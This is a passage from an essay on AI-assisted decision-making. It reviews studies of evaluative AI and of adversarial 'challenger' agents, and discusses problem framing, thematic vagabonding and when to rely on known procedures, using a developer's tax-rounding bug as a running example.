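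Suppose the rounding function passes all its own tests, which would happen 20 per cent of the time if it were faulty and 80 per cent if it weren't. The ratio is one to four, so the weight in base-2 logarithms is −2, which is evidence against a rounding bug. If pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis, the developer can add their weights.

Experimental results are mixed on whether this approach improves decisions. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes two experiments that compared it with recommendations plus explanations, and with explanations alone. People who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions than those who saw recommendations and followed wrong advice less, but they were slightly more likely to reject good advice.

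*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions. Participants engaged little with the evidence, and their thinking resembled that of people using ordinary AI advice. This may explain why the results differ, since a list of evidence helps only if people read it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* warns that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. The positive result came from a paper that introduced its own version of the method, so an independent replication would be useful.

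### AI challengers

A more forceful approach is to have an AI argue against the person. Groups have long appointed a devil's advocate to oppose the prevailing view. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) cites research on two drawbacks of giving this job to a person: people argue less persuasively for views they don't hold, and colleagues may come to dislike them. An AI has no social standing to lose. The paper also cites a study by Chiang and colleagues, in which a devil's advocate built on a language model could improve groups' risk predictions under the right conditions.

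Han and Martelaro tested a challenger on a problem with no single right answer. They asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti. The students worked alone for 20 to 30 minutes, spent about 15 minutes reconsidering their designs in one of three ways, and then revised them.

One group only reviewed their own work. Another followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people the website affects. The third used an adversarial AI agent, built on GPT-4.1, that posted four objections from the viewpoint of people such as residents or city staff. The student marked which objections were useful and which parts of the design to challenge further, and the agent then posted four more.

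Students who used the written steps or the agent reported significantly more reconsideration than those who reviewed their own work, and improved more of their existing ideas. The written steps came from the agent's instructions, so students didn't need to talk to an AI to get these benefits. The agent raised more conflicting viewpoints than the written steps did, and its users added and discarded more ideas. The written steps seem to have reduced the number of new ideas.

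The result for students who reviewed their own work suggests that stopping to reflect has less effect without specific questions to answer, which may also apply to diagnostic time-outs. But the study mainly measured how much students changed and how they felt about it, and more reconsideration doesn't necessarily produce a website that works better for residents.

Designers also choose when objections appear. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), 48 people in Korea held online discussions in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The junior had a reason not to disagree, because the seniors would later rate the junior's teamwork and the ratings affected the rewards. In one condition, an AI posted a counterargument after every eight messages. A fixed schedule guarantees an objection even when everyone seems to agree, which is often when a group most needs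 one. It also produces objections when nothing is wrong, and people may learn to skip them as they do approval prompts.

### When the challenger shares the frame

Suppose the developer asks a second agent to look for flaws in the rounding fix. The second agent reads the conversation and raises three good objections: the patch ignores refunds, it may be slow on large orders, and it has no test for negative amounts. The developer deals with all three and feels more confident, but the objections, like the first agent's ten extra tests, were based on the assumption that rounding was the problem.

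Arguing harder wouldn't change how a team understands the problem. In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, examples chosen to contradict people's guesses did not reliably help them find the rule. The difficulty is more basic in Schrills and Franke's model, where people can adapt their own priorities and their sense of which cues matter, while a machine applies methods to a purpose set by its training or design. An agent told to criticise a fix will probably criticise only the fix, not the decision to make one.

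Han and Martelaro's agent avoids part of this problem because it draws on documents and examples of conflict from professional designers, as well as the student's work. However, the student chooses which directions the second round will examine. This keeps the student in control but also lets them steer the agent away from the assumption that most needs questioning.

The developer can get a more independent challenge by giving the second agent the order, the code, the test and the tax authority's guidance, but not the conversation. The agent's instructions should also require at least one explanation in which the code is correct. Using a different company's model might help too, but it could easily accept the same diagnosis if it reads the same conversation.

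The owner can also test the challenger on old cases. Suppose she has records of 20 past bugs, five of which turned out to be mistakes in the test. She removes the final diagnoses and asks the challenger to review each case. If it flags none of the five faulty tests, it is no use for questioning this frame, even if its other comments are perceptive. She should also count how often it wrongly flags the 15 sound tests.

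### When a team keeps changing the question

On Monday, the shop's team decides the test is wrong. On Tuesday, someone asks whether the shop should calculate tax itself or buy a service that does. On Wednesday, the team discusses whether prices should include tax, and on Thursday whether to sell abroad. These questions are all reasonable, but on Friday the shop is still charging customers the wrong tax.

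The psychologist Dietrich Dörner called this kind of jumping between threads "thematic vagabonding". *Behind Human Error* describes a conflict between revising an assessment and keeping it coherent. People may miss important evidence if their attention never shifts, but they can't form a complete picture if it shifts constantly. The review adds that researchers have done little work on how people manage this conflict.

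This makes Han and Martelaro's results harder to interpret. Students who worked with the agent discarded more ideas than those with the written steps, but counting the changes can't show whether they recognised weak ideas or abandoned good ones too soon.

A team can limit the problem by setting a standard for changing the frame. The new frame should explain something the old one can't and lead to a check the team can carry out soon. "The test assumes a different tax method" meets this standard, because it explains why the two orders need opposite rounding, and someone can look up the rule in an hour. "Should we sell abroad?" doesn't explain the missing cent, so it belongs on a list for later. The team should also write down why it rejected each earlier frame, so that it reopens one only with new evidence.

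### When a known procedure is enough

Many alarms don't require a new understanding of the problem. A pilot with an engine fire needs the engine fire checklist, and debating what the alarm means could be fatal. Argyris himself says that the overwhelming majority of learning in organisations is single-loop, designed to correct errors so that the job gets done. These are good reasons not to build reframing into every halt.

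Treating the effects of a problem can also matter more than understanding it. In one case in *Behind Human Error*, a heart surgery patient's blood pressure fell because of an accidental large dose of a drug that lowers it. The team couldn't find the cause, but they gave drugs to raise the pressure, which was the right treatment. They discovered the mistake only when they went to hang another bag of medicine beside the one that was lowering the pressure. If they had insisted on a diagnosis first, the patient might have died.

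A procedure is the better choice when people recognise the problem, delay is dangerous, and the response would be safe even if the diagnosis were wrong. The last condition is easy to overlook. Raising the patient's blood pressure met it because the treatment made sense whatever the cause, but rewriting 4,000 orders makes sense only if the diagnosis is right.

A team has reason to question its understanding of the problem when a correctly followed procedure hasn't had the expected effect, when the same fault keeps returning, or when two procedures conflict. *Behind Human Error* describes a study of simulated flights by Fischer and colleagues in which every problem the crews faced had a written procedure. The less effective crews still got into difficulty because they traded one problem for another, while the more effective crews noticed how the problems affected each other, which no single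 checklist could cover.

The shop's known procedure is to stop the agent and restore the last working version of the code. This takes a few minutes and prevents the new overcharges, whichever tax method is right. The developer can then look up the tax rule without rushing, and the agent can stay stopped until someone decides whether the code or the test needs to change.
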